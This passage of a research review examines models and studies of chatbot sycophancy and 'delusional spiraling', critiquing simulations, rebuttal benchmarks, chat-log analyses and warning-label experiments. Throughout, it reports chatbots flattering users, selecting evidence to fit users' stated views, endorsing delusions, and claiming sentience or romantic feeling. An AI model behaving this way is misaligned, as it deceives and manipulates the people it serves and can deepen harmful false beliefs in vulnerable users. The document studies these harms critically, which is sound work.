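Ghosh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with their continuous model. They add a term for authentic information and find that it can reverse a false belief if it is strong enough, with the required strength depending on the level of sycophancy. With their equation and a user of no prior leaning (r = 0.5), the information needed to remove the delusional state altogether is 0.33 in the model's units when sycophancy is 50% above the threshold, and 0.90 when it is double the threshold. But in their setup the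 assistant retrieves this information, and if the assistant picks sources that suit the user, the same term strengthens the user's delusion.

### A constant sycophancy rate

In the simulations, the bot's level of sycophancy stays constant throughout a conversation, but real chatbots seem to vary. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing for a preferred answer. Of the failures cited by an automated judge, 94% came after the first of the model's five replies, as did 99% of the most severe ones. If failures had been spread evenly across the replies, 80% would have come after the first, so sycophancy did build up, though by less than the raw figures suggest. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots with users expressing delusional ideas, one rater noted that GPT-4o "would become more and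 more sycophantic", while another saw GPT-5 consistently challenge the user's inaccurate claims.

In the model, flattery is less dangerous when it starts later, because the user has time to learn from honest responses first. If the bot were impartial for ten rounds and then switched to π = 0.8, the chance of a catastrophic spiral would fall from 44% to 26%.

The rate may also vary by subject. Cheng and Reshidi's theory ties the extent of sycophancy to how reliable a chatbot is in a given field, so a single value of π would average over topics with quite different risks.

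*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking to estimate how much each message endorsing a delusion raised the chance of more such messages. The chatbot's effect on the user halved in less than one user turn, whereas in Chandra and colleagues' model a report never loses its influence. This fading should make spirals easier to escape. But the chatbot's influence on its own later messages lasted about three times as long and was the largest in total. A real chatbot may therefore keep supporting a delusion after the user expresses doubt, whereas the simulated one would switch to supporting the doubt. These estimates describe what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed, and most of the logs probably come from people who felt a chatbot had harmed them.

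### Opinions drawn at random

People usually voice their opinions more consistently than the simulated user does. If she always voiced the view she thought more likely, the calculated risk in an unlimited conversation would rise from 31% to 38% at π = 0.5 and from 44% to 47% at π = 0.8. Drawing her voiced opinions at random occasionally gives her support for the truth, so this assumption makes the paper's figures slightly too low.

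A user could also hide her opinion by tossing a coin to decide which view to voice. Her stated view would then give the sycophantic bot no information about her opinion, so its replies would have the same effect as those of the bot that invents facts at random. Her risk of delusional spiraling over 100 rounds at π = 0.5 would be 5% instead of 31%.

### Does the model set an upper bound on human robustness?

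Chandra and colleagues write that their ideal reasoners provide a "theoretical upper bound on the robustness we can expect from humans". Konigsberg likewise argues that whatever misleads an ideal Bayesian must also mislead real people.

The inference fails because other reasoners can be less likely than an ideal Bayesian to become certain of something false. Someone who ignores chatbots has no chance of a chatbot-induced spiral, however poor her other reasoning. A stubborn person is also safer. If a naive user gives each report half its proper weight, it multiplies her odds by about 1.22 instead of 1.5. She then needs 23 more reports for the false claim than for the truth before she is 99% sure of it, while the ideal user needs 12. Her calculated risk of reaching that certainty in an unlimited conversation is 25% at π = 0.5, compared with 31% for the ideal user. With an impartial bot, the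 risks are 0.009% and 0.8%.

The stubborn user also takes longer to learn the truth. Bayes' rule gives the best average accuracy to someone whose model of the source is correct, but it doesn't guarantee the fewest catastrophes, and the naive user's model is incorrect anyway.

People may also do worse than the model's ideal reasoner, since hope, lost sleep or an emerging illness could speed up a spiral. The paper's more cautious claim is easier to defend: if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, it should be no surprise that humans are too.

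### Where the 50–70% estimate comes from

Chandra and colleagues connect π to real chatbots only through the estimate of 50% to 70%, which they describe as an order-of-magnitude figure. They took it from SycEval, a test in which Fanous and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about math and medicine and then challenged the answers. Fanous and colleagues counted any change from right to wrong or from wrong to right as sycophancy, and found it in 58.19% of cases.

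Most of those changes were improvements. The chatbot went from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.52% of cases and from right to wrong in 14.66%. Some of the improvements may have been flattery that happened to be correct, but a chatbot that corrects a mistake when challenged may have reconsidered its answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a later study of how sycophancy arises in training, reuses the test and evaluates only the changes from right to wrong.

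The lower figure is too low for a different reason. A chatbot can only abandon a right answer if it gave one, and since 43.52% of cases went from wrong to right, at most 56.48% can have started right. Among those, the chatbot gave way at least 26% of the time (14.66 ÷ 56.48). The choice makes a large difference to the naive user's calculated risk with a hallucinating sycophant:

| Reading of the SycEval result | π | Chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the false claim |
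|---|---|---|
| All changed answers | 58% | About 35% |
| Right to wrong, as a share of answers that began right | At least 26% | At least 14% |
| Right to wrong, as a share of all cases | 15% | About 6% |

Newer models may do better. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5.6 Luna with 400 questions. GPT-4o graded 23.2% of the answers to the strongest rebuttal as sycophantic, but Gemini 3.8 Flash graded 10.0% of the same answers that way. Changes from right to wrong made up about half of each total. The researchers then read 20 of the cases that Gemini had flagged and their own judge had cleared. Nine were valid corrections, and in the other eleven the chatbot had kept a correct answer that Gemini misgraded.

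The researchers' own test gives higher numbers, with sycophantic failures in 26% to 64% of conversations. But a conversation counted as a failure if just one of its five replies was sycophantic. If failures were independent, which they aren't quite, 6% to 19% of replies would be sycophantic. The researchers also designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy.

Chat logs from people who spiraled provide contrary evidence. According to Konigsberg, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. But those signs can include praise that gives no evidence about any claim, and the logs came from 19 users who reported harm.

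No study here measures π as the model defines it, which is how often a chatbot picks its evidence to suit an opinion the user has just voiced. Rebuttal tests, in which the user challenges a finished answer, cover a slightly different situation. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) notes earlier evidence that chatbots agree more often when the user's stance is in the first prompt than when the user raises it later as an objection. The simulated user always speaks first, so rebuttal tests could understate π for her. Plausible values run from about 5% to 80%, which includes values both below and above the one-in-six threshold.

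### Can the rates be multiplied by a billion users?

Chandra and colleagues argue that small effects matter, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". The arithmetic is right, and it may lead readers to multiply the simulated rates by the number of chatbot users.

Applying the simulated rates to a billion users gives absurd results. Even with a perfectly impartial chatbot, the naive user's 0.7% risk would mean seven million people certain of a falsehood. At π between 0.5 and 0.7, the total would be 310 to 400 million. By OpenAI's estimate, about 700,000 of the same billion users would show possible signs of mania or psychosis. The two counts needn't match, since being certain of a falsehood is not psychosis, but a gap of several hundredfold shows that the simulated rate has little to do with clinical cases.

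The rates apply to people who start undecided, hear 100 replies about one question and have no other source of information. Nobody knows how many real users come close to that description. A weaker version of the paper's point still holds, which is that many people could be harmed even if a warning leaves only a small extra risk. The model gives a reason to expect some extra risk under its assumptions, but measuring that risk in the real population requires data on people.

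### Does a warned user mislead her friends?

Konigsberg extended the model in April 2026 to ask what happens when the user later talks to someone else. The user first has 50 rounds with the chatbot, then ten with a listener who starts at 50% and has never used the chatbot. In each round with the listener, the user reports one piece of evidence, drawn at random according to her own belief. 60% of her reports favor the truth if she is certain of it, 50% if she is undecided, and 40% if she is certain of the false claim. The listener takes every report as honest evidence and updates by Bayes' rule.

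Konigsberg ran 120,465 simulated trials. The measure of harm, called contagion, is how much lower the listener's average belief in the truth is than it would have been with an impartial chatbot.

| Sycophancy rate (π) | Contagion from a naive user | Contagion from an informed user | Informed as a share of naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.9 points | 3.6 points | 91% |
| 0.8 | 9.8 points | 9.4 points | 97% |
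| 1 | 11.4 points | 9.8 points | 86% |

Fewer than 0.2% of the informed users became 99% sure of the false claim themselves, yet Konigsberg reports that informed users passed on 85% to 95% as much distortion as naive users did. Konigsberg concludes that a user's vigilance protects her but hardly protects the people around her.

The measure can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't distinguish false belief from missing information. At π = 1, the warned user knows that she has learned nothing. Her belief stays between 40% and 60% and averages exactly 50%. Her listener's belief therefore also averages 50%, where it began. The 9.8 points of "contagion" are the gap between this listener and one whose friend had learned something from an honest chatbot, and the gap would be the same if the warned user had never opened the chatbot.

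Counting misled listeners gives a clearer picture. The calculated chance that ten reports leave a listener at least 80% sure of the false claim is 5% if the speaker is certain of the truth, 17% if she is undecided and 38% if she is certain of the false claim. At π = 1, half of the naive users are certain of each side, so they mislead about 22% of their listeners, while warned users, who are undecided, mislead about 17%. The gap is still small because the model makes an undecided speaker produce ten pieces of evidence whether she has any or not, and makes the listener believe them. In real life she could say that she doesn't know.

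Konigsberg suggests a different explanation for the result, that a deluded friend sounds odd enough to make people wary while a moderate one doesn't. The simulation can't test this because the listener trusts both speakers equally.

Konigsberg also gives proofs, which an appendix describes as partly sketched. One step assumes that sycophancy lowers the user's expected belief in the truth in every round. But sycophancy raises that belief whenever she is more than 60% sure of the truth, because she then mostly hears her correct opinion repeated. The simulations still show positive contagion from π = 0.3 upwards, but the claim that it occurs at every sycophancy rate remains unproved.

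Konigsberg detected no contagion when informed users talked to a factual sycophant. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, however, informed users had more catastrophic spirals with a factual sycophant than with a hallucinating one. These results can both be true because most informed users learn something from selected truths, but a few are badly misled.

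## Do real people's beliefs move as the model predicts?

The model describes real people only if a chatbot's agreement makes them more confident, their growing confidence shapes what they say next so that they draw more agreement, and the repetition brings some of them to near certainty about something false. Experiments mostly support the claim that agreement raises confidence. Chat logs from people who spiraled suggest that users and chatbots influenced each other, but can't rule out other causes. No experiment has tried to induce a delusion, which Mehta and colleagues say would be unethical.

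### Evidence drawn from the user's own guess

In February 2026, the month Chandra and colleagues submitted their paper, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University made a separate Bayesian argument in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Their chatbot is the milder sycophant described earlier. When the user states a view, h*, it replies with an example, d, of what she could expect to see if h* were true. She can consider any number of hypotheses, not just two, and the probability that she states a given one equals her belief in it.

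By Bayes' rule, her new belief in any hypothesis h is p(d | h) × p(h) ÷ p(d), where p(d) is how likely she thought the example was before she saw it. Her average belief after the exchange is this quantity multiplied by the chance that the chatbot gives her d, added up over all possible examples. To get that chance, add up p(d | h*) × p(h*) over every hypothesis she might have stated. The result is p(d) again, so the two cancel:

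average new belief in h = Σ p(d | h) × p(h) = p(h)

The average belief stays where it started because the examples arrive as often as the user already expected. Each individual still grows surer, because the examples have the same probabilities as if someone had secretly picked one hypothesis at the start, with probabilities matching her initial beliefs, and then drawn honest evidence from it throughout the conversation. If the hypotheses predict different evidence, she ends up certain of the one picked, so a user who initially gave the truth a 10% chance has a 90% chance of becoming certain of something false.

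Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 adults with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people who try this kind of puzzle tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2".

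The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups. The results for four of the groups were as follows.

| Sequences the chatbot showed | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Even numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Even numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
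| Default chatbot, with no instructions about which sequences to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A fifth group had a chatbot that praised their thinking but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of them found the rule.

The chatbot that showed fitting sequences was in effect a factual sycophant. Its instructions required every sequence to obey the real rule, so it misled people only by leaving out the even numbers that would have surprised them. Among participants who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with fitting sequences and fell by 15.8 points with contradicting ones. So people grew more confident in a wrong answer after seeing selected true examples, as the model predicts for the naive user.

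Several of the comparisons were inconclusive. Fitting sequences led to fewer discoveries than contradicting ones (8.4% versus 14.1%), as the researchers expected, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). The default chatbot did significantly worse than the contradicting one only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043), which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction.

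The default chatbot and the one that showed fitting sequences did not differ significantly in either discoveries (p = 0.686) or confidence (p = 0.159). The two also passed Batista and Griffiths's equivalence test, but for discoveries the test allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, a generous margin when the rates were 5.9% and 8.4%.

The fivefold gap between random sequences and the default chatbot is much firmer (p < 0.001), though the researchers had not listed this comparison among their hypotheses in advance. More people dropped out of the random group, with 16.1% giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw fitting sequences. Even if a similar share of the random group gave no final guess and would all have failed, the discovery rate with random sequences would be about 25%.

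It is less clear why the default chatbot confirmed people's guesses. Batista and Griffiths offer training on human approval as one explanation. Another is that the chatbot treated a stated guess as a request to check it and supplied examples that fit.

The experiment tests whether agreement raises confidence. It also includes a short version of the feedback, since when the chatbot tailored its choice of sequence, each guess affected which one came next. Three rounds are too few to show whether the process ends in certainty, and people have little at stake in a number puzzle.

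### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political beliefs with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot affirmed the views of one group, questioned those of another, and had no special instructions for a third. A control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. The later experiments added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

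Talking with the agreeing chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking with the disagreeing chatbots had the opposite effect. This is the most direct support for the claim that agreement raises confidence, because the sample was large and the result covered four topics and four language models.

In the third experiment, some chatbots gave facts for or against the participant's view, and others only validated it or disagreed with it. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on how extreme and certain participants' views were, whereas validation accounted for how much they enjoyed the conversation. The user in the model likewise responds to what looks like evidence, and praise has no effect on her.

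Participants also tended to see the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. Many real people thus made much the same mistake as the model's naive user, whose trust in the bot is one of the model's most questionable assumptions. When given a choice, participants preferred the agreeing chatbots. The simulated user cannot choose its bot, so the model leaves out the possibility that people seek out more sycophantic bots.

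These conversations were brief, and the results don't show whether people's increased certainty changed what they told the chatbot next. They also don't show that people's beliefs became less accurate, since a more extreme view on gun control is not necessarily mistaken.

### Feeling in the right

People also ask chatbots for a second opinion on personal quarrels. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, March 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the poster's behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

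People who received endorsement felt more in the right. On a seven-point scale, they scored about 2.0 and 1.5 points higher in the imagined conflicts and 1.0 point higher in the real ones. They were also 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologize or make amends, respectively. The effect was smallest in the real conflicts, which people knew best, but one point is still substantial after a single conversation.

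The design can't show how much of this came from agreement. It didn't include a neutral chatbot, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap could therefore come from the chatbot's disapproval making people doubt themselves. The before-and-after ratings that Rathje and colleagues collected suggest that both effects occur.

In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, the adviser's endorsement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective. The model predicts the same pattern, since a user who trusts the source more gives its reports more weight. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their trust in it but did not detectably reduce its influence on their judgment.

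Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 leading models endorsed the poster's behavior in 51% of the forum cases where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Chatbots would therefore often agree with people who are wrong about their own conduct. But the experiments measured how people felt only after the conversation, so they don't show whether confidence grew from one message to the next.

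### A study that found no difference in average confidence

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026), Naveed and Fain reported a result less favorable to the model. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas by changing its instructions. The "objective" persona judged claims on their merits, the baseline had no special instructions, and two sycophantic personas validated the user gently or strongly. Each of the 200 participants discussed three policy questions (content moderation, the four-day week, and a ban on single-use plastics) with one persona.

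The personas behaved differently in a separate test. A simulated user repeatedly challenged their answers to factual questions, and the researchers measured how many answers were correct at the end.

| Persona | Correct answers after pressure | Discussions after which confidence fell | Discussions after which the opinion was further from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 13.9% | 19.0% |
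| Baseline | 59.6% | 3.6% | 28.3% |
| Gently sycophantic | 44.7% | 7.0% | 28.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 9.7% | 26.4% |

Participants' confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the change did not differ significantly between personas (p = 0.298). People changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, and this share did not differ significantly between personas either. Talking or thinking about a subject may make people surer of their view whatever the chatbot says.

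The odds that a person's confidence fell were about five times as high with the objective persona as with the baseline. This fits the idea that an independent chatbot gives people more reason to doubt. But the evidence is tentative, because the overall test for differences in how often confidence fell narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.056).

The null result for average confidence is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because participants averaged only 3.4 exchanges per discussion and the model predicts little difference that early. The table gives the naive user's average confidence after three replies, calculated from the paper's settings.

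| Where she starts | After three impartial replies | After three replies from a hallucinating sycophant (π = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 65% sure of the side she then favors | 67% sure of the side she then favors |
| 69% sure of a true claim | 72% | 77% |
| 69% sure of a false claim | 62% | 77% |

An impartial bot also makes an undecided user more confident, because she is learning something. Its effect differs greatly from a sycophantic bot's only for someone who starts out wrong, and the study couldn't identify such people because its policy questions had no right answer. With about 50 participants per persona, it could also easily have missed a gap of a few points.

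The strongly sycophantic persona is harder to fit into the model. Confidence fell after 9.7% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% for the baseline. The difference may be due to chance, or people may have noticed such obvious flattery and discounted it, as the model's informed user does when π is high.

Naveed and Fain tested whether a chatbot's agreement raises people's confidence and found no clear overall effect. Participants had similar numbers of exchanges with every persona, so there is no sign that sycophancy prolonged conversations. The study was too short to test whether repeated agreement leads to certainty.

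### Chat logs from people who spiraled

Experiments on volunteers don't go as far as producing delusions, so the evidence about full spirals comes from people who have already been through one. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by Jared Moore and colleagues, analyzes the logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm, many of them from the Human Line Project's support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the chatbot's model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and used an AI model to label them all. In a sample of 560 labels, the AI's labels matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time.

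Most of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, although one passage of the paper gives the share as more than 70% rather than the 80% mentioned earlier. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots described the user or her ideas as highly significant, for example by calling a remark future "multibillion-dollar IP". They also sometimes explained away evidence against a user's theory, which the simulated bot never does. This could make a real spiral harder to leave, because contrary evidence would persuade the user less, even when she found it herself.

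Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. About half of the 19 logs included new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half included the idea that the AI was sentient.

The median conversation in the logs had 14 messages, or about seven exchanges. A naive user in the model needs at least 12 rounds to become 99% sure of a false claim, so a typical conversation was too short to produce a catastrophic spiral by itself. But the average user had about 20,000 messages in total and could carry a belief from one conversation to the next.

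These logs show that people who spiraled were getting a great deal of agreement, as the model assumes, but not that the agreement caused the spirals. Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so they can't rule out that chatbots flatter healthy users just as often.

### Who influences whom?

Mehta and colleagues also tested whether delusional statements in the logs of 19 such users spread both from user to chatbot and from chatbot to user. Their statistical model predicts whether a message is labeled delusional from the labels of earlier messages, both the sender's own and the other party's.

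The researchers tested whether the chatbots influenced the users at all by refitting the model without that influence. In this simpler version, users drive the delusions and chatbots only echo them. It fitted the logs significantly worse than the full model (p < 0.001).

Including the chatbots' influence on users improved the model's predictions slightly. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit, rose by about 1,494 over some 181,000 user messages, so the model gave the observed labels a probability about 0.8% higher per message on average. With so many messages, even a slight influence would be statistically significant.

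The strength of each path is given in log-odds. The model of Chandra and colleagues uses the same scale for belief, but here it measures the chance of a delusional message.

| Path of influence | Immediate strength | Turns until the effect halves | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User's earlier messages to her later ones | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
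| Chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, consistent with sycophancy. This effect faded so fast that the chatbot's initially weaker influence on the user overtook it after about two turns. On average, the chatbot's accumulated influence multiplied the odds of a delusional message from the user by nearly 1.5.

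The cumulative effect of the chatbot's own earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that it would endorse a delusion again. Mehta and colleagues distinguish this self-consistency from sycophancy and consider it the main reason delusions persisted. If real chatbots sustain delusions this way, making them less sycophantic would solve only part of the problem.

The analysis relies on Granger causality. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if its past helps predict the other's future better than the other's own past does alone. This is weaker than ordinary causation, since a conversation that turned to mystical subjects could make both parties' messages more delusional without either influencing the other. The labeling may also have inflated the short-range effects. The AI model that labeled each message was given the three messages before it, so it may have labeled an ambiguous remark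 by the user as delusional because the chatbot had just said something delusional.

This study comes closest to testing whether the user's statements and the chatbot's replies reinforce each other. It measures users' statements rather than their confidence, so it doesn't test whether the feedback made them falsely certain. It also doesn't test whether the feedback would have had that effect on people who never reported harm.

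### Illness, loneliness and attachment

Other explanations of the spirals give the chatbot's agreement a smaller role. One is that the users were already becoming ill and would have developed delusions anyway. Mehta and colleagues note that radio and television have long supplied the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them.

The comparison of the two statistical models counts against the view that chatbots only echo their users, but it can't exclude an illness that developed during the conversations. The logs don't include official diagnoses. Torres and Brooks had no history of mental illness, but that doesn't rule out a first episode. Moore and colleagues cite a review by Olsen and colleagues of psychiatrists' case notes, which identified 38 patients whom chatbot use may have harmed. They were already in psychiatric care, so the review provides little evidence about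 healthy users.

Agreement and vulnerability could also work together. Many people have mild delusional ideas, and Mehta and colleagues suggest that chatbots may turn some of these into clinical delusions by making people hold them more firmly and think about them more. In this account, sycophancy matters most for people already at risk. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that people don't have to be vulnerable to be swayed, since the effects held after controls for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. But participants in those experiments came to feel somewhat more justified in a quarrel, which is much less serious than psychosis.

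The standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis defines delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in response to conflicting evidence. The simulated user always adjusts her belief at least a little in response to such evidence, however sure she is. The model can therefore describe how someone comes to hold a false belief confidently, but not why a patient keeps a delusion when the contrary evidence is strong. Explaining that requires something outside the model, such as wishful thinking or illness.

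Loneliness fits more easily into the model. A person with few friends hears fewer outside opinions and may spend more time with the chatbot. Both raise the simulated user's risk. Loneliness and sycophancy would then be joint causes, and removing either could prevent a spiral. Moore and colleagues labeled messages in which users said they felt alone, but they didn't test whether lonelier users had worse delusions.

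The logs contain more evidence about emotional attachment. All 19 users expressed friendship or a similar bond with the chatbot. The paper gives the number who expressed romantic interest as 19 in one passage and 15 in another. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages.

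Attachment could explain the spirals without any Bayesian reasoning, since a user in love with a chatbot might believe its claims because she wants them to be true. Expressions of affection correlate with longer conversations but may not cause them, as people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to express affection.

Two experiments suggest that agreement does not change minds mainly through emotion, at least in the short term. Cheng and colleagues varied whether the replies were warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, and found no significant effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right. In the political conversations, one-sided facts raised people's certainty more than validation did. But participants read a single reply or talked only briefly, while the users in the logs had months to form a bond with the chatbot.

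Attachment may affect beliefs by changing how much people trust the chatbot. Moore and colleagues describe the belief that the chatbot was sentient as coming before other delusions, such as users' belief that they had made scientific discoveries with its help. One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character. A user who believes she is talking to a conscious or superhuman mind has more reason to accept what it tells her next. The model's naive user trusts the bot completely from the first message, so the model can't show how that trust develops.

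## Do warnings protect real people?

Chandra and colleagues doubted that knowing about sycophancy would be enough to protect people, partly because Torres and Brooks both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but carried on anyway. In later experiments, warnings about sycophancy slightly lowered people's trust in a chatbot but had no clear effect on what they concluded from it. A warning about political persuasion, however, did make people harder to persuade.

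### People who notice the flattery themselves

Chandra and colleagues also cite four user studies from 2024 and 2025, in which some people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy grew skeptical, as the model's informed user does. One participant compared the chatbot to a yes-man and said "you tend not to take them seriously." Others accepted the flattery or even liked it, including one who thought the chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way."

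A real person can recognize flattery, enjoy it, and never ask whether it makes the chatbot's opinion less reliable. The model leaves out this reaction. Its informed user cares only about whether H is true, so she always discounts flattery once she recognizes it.

A chatbot's friendliness also affects how people respond to its agreement. Yuan Sun and Ting Wang, who ran one of the four studies, found that agreement made a friendly chatbot seem less authentic and lowered people's trust in it, but made a less friendly one seem more authentic and raised their trust. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) describes this as a possible way to manipulate people into trusting chatbots more than they should. Sycophancy may be hardest to recognize when the chatbot's tone is neutral.

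People may also think less of a chatbot for being independent. In the study by Naveed and Fain, participants trusted the objective persona less than the default chatbot, by 0.52 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.78). They also rated it lower on respect than any of the other three personas. Warnings about sycophancy therefore have to overcome a preference for the kind of chatbot they warn about.

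People who notice flattery on their own may differ in other ways from those who don't, so these reactions can't show what a warning would do. Measuring the effect of a warning requires an experiment that gives it to some people at random.

### An experiment with warning labels

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, ran such an experiment with 2,610 people. Each participant had been in a dispute similar to one of four scenarios, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. They discussed their dispute with a chatbot over eight turns, as in the earlier Science study. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable."

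The researchers randomly assigned participants to see one of three banners or none. The banner stayed above the chat for the whole conversation.

- **Basic:** "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- **Sycophancy:** The chatbot is AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- **Impact:** The sycophancy warning, plus a statement that this behavior has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

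Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, how much they had been in the right, and whether they should apologize, make things better or change something about themselves. The table gives the difference between each group and the group with no banner in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Rating | Basic | Sycophancy | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | No clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
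| Trust in its performance | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Its objectivity | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No clear change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The basic banner had no detectable effect. Both sycophancy warnings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but neither significantly changed how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic chatbot without reducing its influence, and so may give a false sense of protection.

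The results support a weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's title. Before collecting data, the researchers decided to treat a banner as having no meaningful benefit only if its confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. The impact banner met that test for willingness to make amends, with a largest plausible improvement of 0.09. Neither sycophancy warning met it for feeling in the right, because the intervals included improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20.

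The evidence that the warnings changed perception but not influence is also weak. They lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and the feeling of being in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, which was not. These effects are too similar to show that the warnings affected one and not the other. The evidence for a difference is stronger for willingness to make amends, which the impact banner barely changed.

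Even so, the warnings probably didn't remove most of the chatbot's influence. In the Science study, people discussing real conflicts felt 1.0 point more in the right if the chatbot endorsed them than if it disapproved. If the standard deviation of such ratings is between 1.5 and 2 points, the estimated effect of the impact banner is 0.14 to 0.18 points, or about a sixth of that gap. At the most favorable end of its confidence interval, the effect would be 0.3 to 0.4 points. The comparison is rough because everyone in the label experiment talked to the sycophantic chatbot and gave ratings only afterwards.

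Ibrahim and colleagues suggest three reasons why people might trust a chatbot less and still be swayed by it:

- A warning addresses people's deliberate judgment of the chatbot, but sycophancy may work through feelings. The banners did not detectably change how understood, validated and cared for participants felt.
- A general warning may not seem to apply to the person reading it, since people often accept that others are biased while doubting that they are themselves.
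- A warning may make people think they understand the chatbot, which could lead them to rely on it more.

The unchanged feelings fit the first explanation. So does a 2010 study by Chan and Sengupta that the researchers cite, in which flattery still influenced people who had recognized it as insincere. But the Science study found that a warm tone had no significant effect on how right people felt, so any emotional influence would have to come from the endorsement itself. The third explanation fits less well, because participants who saw a sycophancy warning were less inclined to use the chatbot again. The experiment didn't test any of the three explanations directly.

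### A warning that did reduce persuasion

Orchinik and Rand (2026) reported a more encouraging result in September, in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a chatbot tried to change participants' political views. It argued against each participant's initial position, or in a randomly chosen direction if that position was near the middle of the scale.

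Some participants read a four-sentence warning before the conversation. It said that chatbots can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively by "emphasizing one side of an issue."

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.9). In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). A third group received the warning and also learned which answer the chatbot would argue for. The reduction in this group was 3.5 points, not significantly different from the reduction with the warning alone.

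Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut the change in people's opinions by 48% (37% to 59%). That share is less certain than the interval implies. When they combined the results in points instead of percentages, warnings reduced the change by an average of 2.1 points. The average change without a warning was 8.4 points, so the reduction could also be about a quarter, though the 8.4-point figure is very imprecise (confidence interval 0.5 to 16.3).

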